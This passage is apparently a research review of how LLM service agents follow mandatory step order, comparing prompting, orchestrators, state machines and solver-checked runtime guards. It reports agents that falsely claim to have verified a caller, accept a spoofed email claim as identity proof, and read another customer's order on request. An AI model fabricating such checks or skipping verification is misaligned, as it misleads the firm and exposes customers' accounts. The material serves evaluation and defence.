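Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) used a safer method when they tested banking agents in *τ-Knowledge*. When a conversation exceeded the limit, their software removed the oldest quarter of the document search results and left a note that the agent could repeat the search. This is safer because the agent can look up a policy again, whereas it can't recover a customer's spoken agreement unless something recorded it. The software removed results in only 1% to 3% of one model's runs, so the test provides little evidence of how much truncation hurts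 performance.

Some evidence from puzzle games suggests that how software handles a model's history affects its performance. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and used compaction, which condenses older parts of the history. The result reflects both settings together, and the games have no customers or legal notices, so it is only a rough guide to service calls.

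### Prohibitions and requirements

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, April 2026) tested whether models keep some kinds of rules better than others as a conversation grows. The study covered 12 models and 4,416 conversations about a fault in a web application. At turn 2, the model read a policy file with eight rules about the format of its answers. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. At some point between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the fault, and a program checked the report against each rule.

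The table shows how often three of the models kept selected rules, with 30 conversations behind nearly every figure.

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3: no bullet points | 73% | 53% | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3: no code blocks | 100% | 93% | 77% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3: never use "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3: include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
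| Qwen 3.5: no bullet points | 60% | 37% | 27% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5: end with an audit tag | 47% | 23% | 40% | 33% |
| Gemma 4 31B: no bullet points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mistral's reports increasingly used bullet points despite the ban but never left out the incident number, so a firm that checked only for the number would have missed these violations. Gemma's compliance barely declined, with two violations in 363 conversations.

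Gamage concludes that models stop following prohibitions over long conversations but keep following requirements, though some results for individual rules don't fit this pattern. Mistral still followed the bans on "however" and the first person almost perfectly at turn 25. Qwen broke the requirement to add an audit tag far more often than it broke any prohibition except the one on bullet points. Technical reports often contain bullet points and code blocks, so the bans on these may have failed because the models had a strong tendency to use them.

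In some conversations, Gamage added definitions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. Failures rose with the number of tokens, while the number of turns had no detectable effect of its own. Gamage also compared the cloud definitions with neutral ones of at least the same length in two other models, and attributed 62% of the added failures in one model, and all of them in the other, to the content of the cloud definitions. This is another reason to remove tools that an agent doesn't need.

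All eight rules concerned formatting, and Gamage did not test whether compliance declines at the same rate for rules with real consequences. The model also found the rules in a file during the conversation. A firm would normally put its procedure in the agent's instructions, which models may treat as more important.

The study doesn't settle how ordering rules fare either, because Gamage tested none, so what follows is an inference. The rule "Don't ask for confirmation until you have given the notice" contains both a prohibition and a requirement. If the prohibition weakens during a long call, the agent may ask too early. The weakened prohibition does no harm if the agent reliably gives the notice at its usual point, but the agent may not be that reliable. Gamage acknowledges that Mistral could copy the incident number from its own earlier messages, whereas an agent that gives a notice once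 per call has no earlier example to copy.

### Rules that a model can repeat but doesn't follow

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, October 2026) examined whether models that break a rule late in a conversation have lost track of it. The user set one lasting rule, such as a length limit or a writing style. Later requests put mild social pressure on the model to break the rule without mentioning it. For example, a user who had asked for exactly three bullet points in every answer might ask for the pros and cons of each approach, which invites a longer answer.

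The researchers tested seven models at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, collecting 875 responses in total. A response passed only if it followed the rule and answered the current request. DeepSeek-v4-Flash passed every time, five other models passed between 90.4% and 98.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 62.4% of the time. The average pass rate hardly changed as conversations got longer, going from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12.

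In a smaller test, the researchers extended the conversations of three models to 50 turns.

| Turn | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 96% | 54% | 100% |
| 20 | 92.5% | 47.5% | 100% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| 50 | 82.5% | 32.5% | 95% |

Some of this decline may come from poor answers to the current request rather than broken rules. The researchers also ran a separate test, without Gemini, that scored only compliance with numerical, format and logical rules. Six models complied 94.4% of the time at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50. GPT-5.4 scored 91.7% at both points.

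For each of the 79 failures in the main test, the researchers returned to the same point in the conversation and asked the model to list its current rules. In 70 cases (88.6%), it correctly stated the rule it had just broken. GPT-5.4, for example, had a rule never to recommend a product above $50 but suggested $349 headphones eight turns later. This resembles the banking experiment, in which models always correctly identified their current step but often chose the wrong next one.

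The 88.6% figure is uncertain. Gemini accounts for 47 of the 79 failures, and in the main test it could state the rule in 43 of them. But in a follow-up with ten conversations per model, Gemini never stated the rule correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only once. In at least one case, Claude followed the rule but refused to state it. Whether or not a model can state a rule when asked, its answer is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it will follow the rule.

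*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) reports much less trouble in conversations of up to 200 turns. Ma and Liu gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek models 12 facts and rules to remember, then added 400 to 800 words of distracting text at every turn. The models retained the key facts and instructions far better than expected. However, each turn also required a summary or an answer that depended on those facts, so the models probably kept repeating them, whereas a bank's agent may have no reason to mention a notice until it is due.

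### Finding the rules among 700 documents

The agents in these studies were given their rules. τ-Knowledge, published in March 2026 as part of Sierra's τ³-Bench, tests agents that must find the rules first. Its banking domain has 97 tasks and 698 linked documents on a fictional bank's products, procedures and tools. An average task depends on about 19 documents and takes between nine and ten tool calls. The agent can use 51 tools only after finding their names in the documents, so a failed search can leave it unable to act.

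The agent's instructions always include one ordering rule. Before it discusses or changes a customer's account, the agent must match two of four details (date of birth, email, phone number and address) and log the verification with a tool call. A name or user ID isn't enough. The agent has to read the customer's record to make the comparison, so the rule can't forbid every lookup before verification. But the agent must not tell the customer anything from the record until the customer is verified.

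The best agent, GPT-5.2 searching the documents with command-line tools, completed 25.5% of tasks. No agent that had to search for its documents succeeded in all four attempts on more than 13.4% of tasks. Shi and colleagues also varied how the agents got the documents, which helps separate the difficulty of finding the rules from that of applying them.

| Model | No documents | All 698 in the prompt | Agent searches, best method | Only the required documents |
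|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% | 11.9% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.8% | 11.1% | 15.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 8.8% | 20.6% | 36.3% |

The models did far worse when the prompt contained all 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens, than when it contained only the ones they needed. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that it can paste in its whole policy manual just because the context window is large enough. Irrelevant text may be a bigger obstacle than the length of a procedure, since a model has handled a 55-node insurance procedure from its prompt.

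Better search wouldn't solve the whole problem either. Even when given exactly the right documents, the best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, completed only 39.7% of tasks.

Ordering errors made up a small share of the failures. Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed runs, then grouped the explanations. About 23% of the failures involved inefficient searches or unjustified assumptions, 14.5% involved products whose terms depended on one another, and only about 5% came from doing tasks in the wrong order. Another 4% came from trusting the customer. For example, agents credited an account because the customer said her disputes had been approved, although the system showed one still under review. This was also an ordering error, because the agents should have waited for the approval before crediting the account.

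When an agent follows a customer's order of steps instead of the required one, it can be hard to tell whether it never found the rules or found them and failed to apply them. In one task, a customer wants to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. One document bars customers with a closed account from opening a business account. Another requires an existing account at least 14 days old to open the new savings account, and closing the old checking account would leave only one that is 12 days old. The agent therefore has to open both new accounts before closing anything, and explain why when the customer objects.

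The 5% figure probably understates the problem. An agent that fails to find the right tool may never reach the point where order matters. The score also depends on the final database, so a run that never logs the verification fails, but one that logs it too late might pass. As in the original τ-bench, the test detects a wrong order mainly when it changes the result.

Scores have roughly doubled since March. GPT-5.5 reached 37.4% by May, according to ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard from an independent testing company, now ranks Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The company ran these tests itself, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the test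 as a legacy evaluation, and some of the newest models may never receive a score. The leader fails nearly half the tasks, but the published scores don't show how many of those failures involve step order.

### Repeating the rules

An obvious remedy is to repeat the rules during the conversation. Gamage recommends doing so before compliance with a prohibition falls below 50%, which for Mistral means about every ten turns, but reports no experiment that tried it. A bank would need to repeat the rules much earlier, because at 50% compliance half its calls would break a rule.

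Zhu and Yuan tested reminders by restating the rule after each of the 79 failures and telling the model to resume following it. The model recovered fully in about 49 cases (62%), though it might have recovered in some of them without a reminder. For many ordering rules, recovery after a failure comes too late.

They also compared a plain reminder with a fuller method at turn 12. The fuller method showed the model the current rule at every turn, reworded the rule as a condition that software could check, and had the model retry up to twice if its answer failed.

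| Model | No reminder | Reminder | Fuller method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96.0% | 97.6% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 65.6% | 78.4% |

The plain reminder removed between a quarter and two-fifths of the failures. For GPT-5.4 and Qwen, the gain was only 1.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Zhu and Yuan attribute 62% of the fuller method's benefit to repeating the rule at every turn, which used about 13% more tokens. The checks and retries contributed another 24% but slowed responses. Gemini's average response time rose from 1.8 to 3.8 seconds, which callers would notice.

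Reminders are easy enough to add that they are worth trying, especially with a weaker model, but none of these tests involved the order of steps. With the fuller method, GPT-5.4 still failed in 0.8% of responses, or about one in 125.

Outdated reminders can do harm. Zhu and Yuan had users change or withdraw a rule partway through 35 conversations. Without a reminder, the models followed the old rule in one conversation. When the software kept repeating the old rule, they followed it in 26. When it repeated the updated rule, they never followed the old one.

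A firm can safely repeat a rule such as "verify the caller before discussing the account" because it stays the same throughout a call, but a reminder of progress can become false. "The caller is verified" stops being true if she hands the phone to her husband, as does "the customer has confirmed the draft" if the agent edits it. If the model keeps this record itself, it can make the same mistakes as before, and the reminder will then repeat them at every turn. Software that reads the tool results and updates each step as it happens would keep a more reliable record.

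## Letting a program choose the next step

Software that records completed steps can also use that record to choose the next step, which makes the software an orchestrator. The model still talks to the customer, but it no longer has to track its place in the procedure. Researchers disagree about whether this works better than giving a strong model the whole procedure, partly because they have measured different things.

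### A state machine for the disputed debit

A bank could write its process for handling a disputed debit as the state machine below. The program checks the conditions in the last column, and the model can't change them.

| State | Model's instructions | Model's tools | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | Ask for two identifying details | Identity check | The check returns "match": go to Find. Three failed checks: go to Staff |
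| Find | Establish which payment the customer disputes | Transactions on the verified account | The customer has chosen one transaction: go to Notify |
| Notify | None (the program plays the notice) | None | The whole message has played: go to Draft |
| Draft | Record what the customer says went wrong | Draft form | Every field has an entry, and the amount matches the transaction: go to Confirm |
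| Confirm | Read out the draft and ask for a yes | Form for recording the answer | "Yes" to the latest draft: go to Submit. A change: go back to Draft |
| Submit | None (the program files the dispute) | None | The dispute system returns a reference number: end |
| Staff | None (a human colleague takes over) | None | The colleague closes the case: end |

In every state where the model speaks, it can also search the bank's public information, such as opening hours.

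Trace B can't occur under this design because every automated path to the confirmation goes through the notice. The program also plays the notice in fixed wording, so the model can't leave out the address. But a customer who hangs up during the identity check has already reported an error without hearing the notice. The bank needs a separate rule for calls that end early, such as passing the case to staff straight away.

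### One call, with a failed check and a change of subject

Suppose the customer calls and says she never authorized the $100 debit. The program starts in Verify, and the model asks for her date of birth and the phone number on her account. She gives an old number, so the identity check returns "no match" and the program stays in Verify. The model could misread this result and wrongly thank her for verifying her identity, but that wouldn't expose her account, because the model has no tool for listing transactions in Verify.

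While she looks for the right number, she asks whether her local branch opens on Saturdays. The model looks up the hours, answers, and asks for the number again. Her question doesn't change the program's state, so the model can't lose track of the current step. She then asks for her balance, and the model has to explain that it can't retrieve it yet.

*Agent-S* (Kulkarni, 2025) describes a similar way of handling side questions from sellers on the online retailer Flipkart. When a seller asks where to find a product's listing number, the agent searches the help documents, answers, and repeats its request. If it has to repeat the same action more than twice, it ends the procedure with a polite message. However, a model chooses each next step after reading the procedure and a record of what has happened. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly in 97.8% of 1,221 test states, so at most 27 of the 220 test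 sessions contained a wrong choice.

A stricter design can leave harmless questions unanswered. Balaji and colleagues describe a call in which a telecom company's verification tool failed because of a server error, and the customer asked whether there was an outage downtown. GPT-4o, with the whole procedure in its prompt, said yes. GPT-4o-mini, under an orchestrator, said it had no tool to check. The procedure required verification first, so only the second agent complied. But news of an outage is hardly private, and the second agent gave the customer no help because the company's own system had failed. The company could make the outage tool available before verification, but someone has to anticipate the question.

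The disputing customer passes the identity check on her second attempt, and the program moves to Find. She picks out the $100 debit, hears the notice, and describes what happened. When the model reads out the draft, she replies, "Yes, but add that my card went missing on Monday." The model should record this as a change, which sends the program back to Draft. She then has to say yes to the new draft, because the condition requires a yes to the latest one. If the model records a plain "yes" instead, the program will submit a dispute that leaves out the missing card, even though every step happened in order.

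She doesn't have to hear the notice again, because it concerns her report rather than a particular draft. In the insurance call that GPT-5.4-mini mishandled, the notices applied to a particular draft, so a state machine for that procedure would have to return to an earlier state when the draft changed. Whoever writes the program must decide which completed steps each kind of change cancels.

### Where an orchestrator helped

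Balaji and colleagues built JourneyBench to compare the two designs. It has 703 conversations about online shopping, loan applications and telecommunications, with GPT-4o playing the customer. A language model drafted ten procedures, and five contact-center workers reviewed each one. The researchers used three of the four that all five reviewers approved.

The test gives a conversation a score of zero if any tool call is missing, extra or out of sequence. Otherwise, the score is the share of tool inputs that the agent got right. The orchestrator used coded conditions to choose each branch. For example, after a risk assessment, a result of "acceptable" led to one step and "high" led to another.

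| Model and conversations | Whole procedure in the prompt | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, average of the three fields | 0.564 | 0.717 |
| GPT-4o, everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| GPT-4o, a tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| GPT-4o, the customer lacks a required detail | 0.309 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4o-mini, average of the three fields | 0.437 | 0.649 |
| GPT-4o-mini, everything works | 0.720 | 0.718 |
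| GPT-4o-mini, a tool fails | 0.326 | 0.816 |
| GPT-4o-mini, the customer lacks a required detail | 0.263 | 0.414 |

With an orchestrator, the smaller model scored higher on average than GPT-4o did without one. When everything worked, the orchestrator made no difference to either model. The whole gain came from conversations in which a tool failed or the customer lacked a required detail. Precedence rules matter most in these cases, because the earlier step hasn't succeeded and the agent has to stop. A firm that compared the two designs only on conversations without these problems would miss the orchestrator's benefit.

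Two weaker models also improved, Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0.253 to 0.578 and Llama 3.3 from 0.252 to 0.330. All four models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how much an orchestrator would help a current model.

GPT-4o scored only 0.530 when a detail was missing, even though a program controlled the agent's steps. Some failures came from the simulated customer, which occasionally invented the missing detail or ended the call too early. The agents also called tools at the right time but with wrong information. When one customer gave her credit score as 720, GPT-4o used 700, an example from the tool's description, both with and without the orchestrator. The state machine can't catch this error unless it compares the number with a reliable record.

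### Showing the model its progress or telling it what to do

An orchestrator keeps a record of progress and acts on it. A firm might hope to get the same benefit more cheaply by only showing the record to the model. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this with an agent that ran a purchasing project. The user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and sometimes mentioned steps the agent had already finished. A run succeeded only if the agent carried out every step it should have and no others, and repeated a step only when the user asked.

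The table gives the success rates of Qwen3-235B on projects with ten steps, based on 128 runs for each figure.

| What the model received | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% | 80% |
| An instruction about the current request | 84% | 88% |

Without reasoning, the model often failed to follow the checklist. In one run it wrote that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then repeated the step. A direct instruction, such as a line stating that the step was already done, worked much better. When the software also blocked actions that broke the rules, the success rate was 98%.

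Reasoning removed most of the difference, and the remaining gaps in the right-hand column could be due to chance. But on projects with 15 steps and more dependencies between them, the reasoning model succeeded in 63% of runs with the conversation alone, 88% with the checklist and 95% with instructions. A firm that uses a reasoning model may therefore get much of the benefit from a checklist that software keeps accurate.

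### Releasing one step at a time

*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) is the largest comparison of the two designs, with 15,475 trials on 13 sets of tasks from SOP-Bench, the business test that scores only final outputs. Four open-weight models worked from the same procedures, rewritten to state every requirement explicitly and name the tool for each step. The model either had the whole procedure in its prompt or received one step at a time from a server, which waited for the model to report that it had finished before releasing the next.

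This server is simpler than the state machine for the disputed debit. It relies on the model's report, so a false report would release the next step. It also leaves the model to choose between branches within the steps it receives.

| Model | Adherence, whole procedure | Adherence, one step at a time | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | −2.5 points |
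| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | −3.8 points |

Adherence rose for every model, while the three more capable models gave fewer correct answers. Ministral's gain in correct answers could be chance.

A regulated firm shouldn't have wanted some of the lost answers. In the tasks about verifying a business, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers under prompting came from runs that skipped most of the prescribed checks. Releasing one step at a time cut this share to between 0% and 8%. DeepSeek's correct answers on these 90 tasks fell from 73 to 35, but 36 of the original 73 had bypassed the procedure. The number of correct answers that followed the procedure barely changed for DeepSeek, from 37 to 35, and rose for Kimi, from 37 to 54.

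However, adherence is a weak measure of whether a model followed the procedure. A run counted as adherent if the model called at least half of the expected tools, in any order and with any inputs. An agent that opened an account and then verified the customer would pass. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, the gain reversed for two models, with GLM's adherence falling from 87% to 84% and Kimi's from 89% to 83%.

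The reversal isn't conclusive either, because SOP-Bench doesn't list which tools each case requires. The researchers tried to infer the list from successful runs, but prompting and the step-by-step method each looked worse when the list came from the other method's runs. They conclude that bypassed procedures drop for Ministral under every definition they tried, but that the result for the more capable models depends on the definition.

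The study's closest measure of order is the share of adherent runs that followed the most common sequence of tool calls. This share rose for all four models, but the increase was statistically significant only for DeepSeek (65% to 78%) and GLM (70% to 77%). Even this measure shows only how consistent the runs were, because the most common sequence could itself violate the required order.

The results also depended heavily on the kind of procedure. The table gives the average change across the four models in correct answers from runs that followed the procedure.

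| Tasks | Change |
|---|---|
| Detecting fake web traffic | +39.8 points |
| Patient intake | +13.3 points |
| Verifying a business | +7.6 points |
| Customer service | −3.4 points |
| Detecting referral abuse, version 2 | −14.0 points |
| Classifying videos | −21.6 points |

The largest gains came where prompted models had often abandoned the procedure. Procedures with many branches had the largest losses. Schabert and Peters attribute the losses to the model's inability to look ahead. A model that can see only step 4 may choose a category that step 7 would have ruled out. A server that chose branches from tool results might avoid some of these losses, but Schabert and Peters did not test one.

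A mistake in the procedure also does more damage when the model isn't shown the surrounding steps. In an early trial on customer service, the step-by-step method scored 14 points lower than prompting. The procedure listed the conditions for escalating a case before the conditions for marking it resolved, so the model escalated cases it should have marked resolved. Reversing the two reduced the gap to four points. The researchers found such faults by reading the step-by-step records and fixed them before the main trials. Because the main trials used the same set of tasks, the fixes may have biased the comparison toward the step-by-step method.

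Each trial cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much because the model processed the growing conversation again at every step. Kimi took 81 seconds per case instead of 37. That delay may be acceptable for back-office work, but a bank would have to check that callers weren't left waiting in silence. Reusing the unchanged part of each prompt, which the researchers did not do, would cut the extra cost substantially.

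### The case for leaving the procedure in the prompt

*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, April 2026) argues that orchestrators are no longer useful. The paper compares 1,200 simulated conversations, all with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent. The procedures covered travel booking (14 steps), technical support for the video service Zoom (14 steps), and insurance claims (55 steps).

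In half of the conversations, the agent had the whole flowchart in its prompt. In the other half, LangGraph, a widely used framework for building orchestrators, gave the agent the instructions for one step at a time. The agent, the procedures and the customers' circumstances were the same in both halves. Claude Sonnet then scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without being told which design had produced it. A score of 3 or lower for task success counted as a failure.

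| Procedure | Failures with the procedure in the prompt | Failures under LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 11.5% | 24% |
| Zoom support | 0.5% | 9% |
| Insurance claims | 5% | 17% |

The prompted agent averaged higher than the orchestrated agent on all five criteria in all three fields. Since Claude might favor text it had written freely, the researchers had GPT-4.1 judge all 1,200 conversations again. GPT-4.1 gave the prompted agent significantly higher scores in 11 of the 15 comparisons and the orchestrated agent in none. The prompted agent's advantage in how natural the conversation sounded almost disappeared, but its advantages in task success, accuracy and consistency remained.

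Dennis and colleagues attribute the result to the orchestrated model receiving instructions for only the current step, so it writes a sensible next message without a plan for the rest of the call. The orchestrator also adds a new kind of mistake, because choosing the wrong branch affects every later step. In one insurance claim from a driver who had hit a deer, the prompted agent reached a resolution, but the orchestrator returned to questions he had already answered and never reached a settlement.

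The orchestrator also made 1.2 to 1.7 times as many calls to the model. It was still 22% to 29% cheaper per conversation, because it didn't send the whole procedure with each call. But putting even the longest procedure in the prompt cost only about 22 cents per conversation, which is little to pay for so many fewer failures.

This is strong evidence that orchestration can make a conversation worse. It is much weaker evidence about mandatory order, because no program chose the branches. At each decision point, LangGraph prompted Claude to pick one and then followed that choice. The agent therefore could no longer see the whole procedure, and no code checked its decisions. A bank that built its orchestrator this way could get worse conversations without more reliable step order.

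Coded conditions would prevent only some of these wrong turns. A program can test whether an identity check returned "match", but it needs a model to interpret what a traveler wrote before it can tell whether the traveler is happy with an itinerary. Zhang and colleagues found that a few such misreadings can make many projects fail. When another model reworded the users' requests, the share that their software matched to the right step fell from 100% to just under 98%. The success rate with instructions fell from 92% to 58%, because a project involved dozens of requests and one wrong instruction, stated confidently, could spoil it. The rate with a checklist hardly changed.

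The task success scores also call for caution because the judge didn't count broken precedence rules, and the published judging instructions don't list the steps that had to come first. To earn full marks, an agent had to move through all the stages and reach a clear end, so an agent that correctly refused to continue without a required detail could score as a failure if the conversation ended inconclusively.

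Both agents also lacked tools. In the deer claim, the prompted agent asked for a name and policy number, then said it had confirmed the driver's information, though it had no records to check. The judge gave it 5 out of 5 for task success. The orchestrated agent also claimed to have verified the driver. In a real call, this would be a fabricated identity check, and the test had no way to detect it.

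Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that orchestration may help when the model is less capable or when an agent uses tools connected to outside systems. Almost every procedure in which a bank would want to enforce step order involves such tools.

### The same question with tools

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) offers a more relevant comparison for a bank. It gave GPT-5.4 tools and checked the order of its steps. The paper turned τ²-bench's telecom policy into a graph of required steps. In one version, the agent had the graph in its prompt. In another, a second copy of GPT-5.4 read the conversation before each reply to the customer, judged which steps were complete, and gave the agent instructions for the next step. Ordinary code stored the agent's position in the graph.

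The researchers also tested *FlowAgent* (2025), a system that stops the agent from moving to a step whose prerequisites are incomplete and tells it why. The table shows the pass^4 score on 40 telecom tasks.

| Design | All four attempts succeeded |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 25.0% |
| Agent with the graph in its prompt | 32.5% |
| FlowAgent | 35.0% |
| Second model tracking progress, without the graph | 35.0% |
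| Second model tracking progress, with the graph | 67.5% |

Putting the graph in the prompt helped only slightly here. On the online shop's tasks, it lowered pass^4 from 57.5% to 35%, while outside tracking with the graph raised it to 72.5%. The second model alone doesn't explain the telecom result either, since it helped little without the graph.

These are outcome scores, but the researchers also checked the order of steps in the telecom traces. Two of them independently listed the required order of events for each task, such as diagnosis before repair and consent before a change, and then reconciled their lists. The agent alone got both the outcome and the order right in 17.5% of 160 runs. With outside tracking and the graph, it did so in 56.2%.

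This result is evidence that even a capable model can benefit from outside control. It doesn't show that a coded state machine would do as well, because a model still judged whether each step was complete. The control was also partly advisory. The software removed the agent's first unauthorized attempt to change a record, but if the agent ignored the correction and tried again before the customer's next message, the software let it through. More than 40% of the runs still failed on outcome or order, and the second model added about 40 cents to the cost of each conversation.

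### What Salesforce says it changed

Salesforce, whose Agentforce product lets businesses build service agents, has moved from prompts toward state machines. In a guide for software architects, Salesforce says its earlier design let the model make every decision in real time, with no guaranteed path. The same request could lead to different steps on different runs, and an agent that passed its tests could behave differently with customers. If a conversation went off topic, the agent could lose information the customer had given or return to a step the customer had already completed. Salesforce adds that "the agent decided" is not an acceptable explanation in a compliance review.

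*Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, an article by Phil Mui on the company's engineering blog, describes a case from early testing in which an engineer gave a refund agent "my very valid and very verified email." The agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to issue the refund. Mui says the company had been caught between endlessly adjusting prompts and writing decision trees that broke when customers phrased things unexpectedly.

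The new version has been generally available since February 2026. A developer writes a script that combines fixed logic with instructions for the model. Salesforce's software converts the script into a graph, and a state machine runs it, calling the model only when there are instructions to interpret. In the refund procedure, the agent can't proceed until a verification function returns success, however the customer describes her email address.

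Salesforce's guide uses a bank transfer as an example. The script collects the two accounts and the amount, then checks the amount against a limit and the available balance. The transfer tool doesn't appear in the model's list of tools until a variable called "validation_passed" is true. If the customer asks an unrelated question, the variables keep their values, so the agent can resume where it stopped. The model still explains a refusal and offers alternatives, such as transferring a smaller amount.

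The guide also warns about mistakes that would undermine this design. If the developer lets the model set "validation_passed", the order depends on the model's judgment again. If a tool sends its result straight to the customer, checks that the developer placed after the model's turn don't run. And if the condition for using a tool stays true after the tool has run, the agent may call it repeatedly, which could send the same transfer twice.

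A model, usually a small one trained for the task, often still decides which part of the system handles a request. If it misclassifies a disputed debit as a general payment question, the customer may never enter the dispute procedure, and then none of its checks will run.

Salesforce is describing its own product and gives no figures for how often agents skipped steps before and after the change. Its account is therefore useful mainly as a description of the problems that led a large supplier to abandon prompt-only control. A bank that buys such a system would still have to test its own scripts, including what happens when a check fails and the customer asks for something else.

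## Blocking an action taken out of turn

A runtime guard lets the model choose its own path and intervenes only when a proposed tool call would break a rule. The bank writes only the ordering rules that matter, whereas a state machine would require it to write out every route through the conversation. If the disputing customer asks about branch opening hours before passing the identity check, the agent can look them up because no rule forbids it, but the guard blocks any attempt to read her transactions at that point.

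Agent-C, the guard that Kamath and colleagues built, sits between the model's request and the firm's code. It provisionally adds the proposed call to the trace and checks the updated trace against the rules. It then either lets the code run or rejects the call and has the model try again. Agent-C covers every rule about tool calls that the firm encodes. CXBENCH's controlled submission works similarly but protects only a single action.

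### Reading an order only after identifying its owner

In Agent-C's simulated shop, the rule for reading an order can be written like this:

The agent may read an order only if the order exists and an earlier user lookup returned the order's owner.

The trace contains the result of the user lookup but not the order's owner. The guard must check who owns the order before the agent may see it, so the developers of the shop's tools supply small read-only functions, such as one that returns an order's owner. The guard runs these functions itself and doesn't rely on ownership claims from the model or the customer.

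In one test, a customer called Aarav Anderson wanted to exchange two kettles. The small open-weight model Qwen3-8B first proposed reading his order. The table shows how the guard decides each call. The call in the last row didn't occur in this conversation.

| Proposed call | User identified so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read Anderson's order | nobody | reject |
| Find a user by name and ZIP code | nobody | allow |
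| Read Anderson's order | Anderson | allow |
| Read another customer's order | Anderson | reject |

After the rejection, the model looked Anderson up and completed the exchange. Nobody had programmed that sequence.

Another test customer, Sophia Hernandez, identified herself correctly and then asked to return a laptop from an order that belonged to someone else. Her instructions were to insist that the other account was also hers, under an email address she had forgotten. Agent-C rejected the attempt to read the order because its owner didn't match the identified customer, and the model eventually transferred her to a human.

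### Checking whether the trace can still comply

Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a solver. A solver is a program that determines whether any assignment of values makes a set of formulas true. For each proposed call, the guard asks:

Is (trace so far, plus the proposed call) ∧ (rules) satisfiable?

The symbol ∧ means "and". The unknown part is the rest of the conversation, so the solver returns yes if at least one possible continuation would satisfy every rule. When Qwen3-8B proposed reading the order first, the solver returned no, because the rule required an earlier identification and no later action could meet that requirement.

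Requiring the trace to satisfy every rule after each action would be too strict. Suppose an agent must close every file it opens. Just after it opens a file, the trace doesn't yet satisfy this rule, so the strict requirement would prevent the agent from ever opening one. The solver instead returns yes, because the agent can still close the file.

The guard releases a call only if the solver returns yes within a time limit, which Kamath and colleagues set at two minutes per check. Otherwise, the guard discards the call. This is safe, but few callers would wait two minutes.

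How the guard's software retries a rejected call depends on the firm's access to the model. With an open-weight model, the software can read the probability of every possible next token. It generates the tool's name and then the inputs one by one, checking that each has the right type. If the solver rejects the finished call, the software erases the tokens back to the tool's name and samples again, with a penalty that makes the same violation less likely. Providers of closed models don't expose all these probabilities, so the software has to discard the whole response and send the prompt again.

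Both methods prevent forbidden calls, but re-prompting uses more tokens. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-8B generated an average of 899 tokens per step with re-prompting and 415 with regeneration. It also completed slightly fewer tasks with re-prompting, 36.7% compared with 39.3%. If the model runs out of attempts, the software adds a harmless error message to the conversation and executes nothing.

### What the soundness theorem promises

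Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules and the guard returns a tool call, adding that call keeps the trace compliant. This follows from the algorithm, which returns an ordinary tool call only if the solver's check passes. An empty trace complies with any satisfiable set of rules, so the guarantee extends from the first call to each later one, regardless of the conversation's length or pressure from the customer.

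The theorem holds for any model and any customer, so it is much stronger evidence than even 30,000 clean test runs, which would apply only to customers like those in the test.

The guard doesn't guarantee that the model will find a permitted call, so an agent could comply perfectly without helping anyone. It also checks only tool calls, so it wouldn't catch an agent that made up information or gave subjective recommendations in its messages, both of which the shop's policy forbids.

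The proof also assumes that no other process changes the records while the agent is working. In a bank, many systems write to the same account. If a guard confirms that the balance covers a transfer and a card payment then lowers the balance, the transfer could go through even though the account no longer has enough money. To prevent this, the bank would need to lock the record or have the payment system check the balance again.

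### Results with and without the guard

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the original τ-bench tasks. They counted a task as successful only if the agent completed it and followed the encoded policy.

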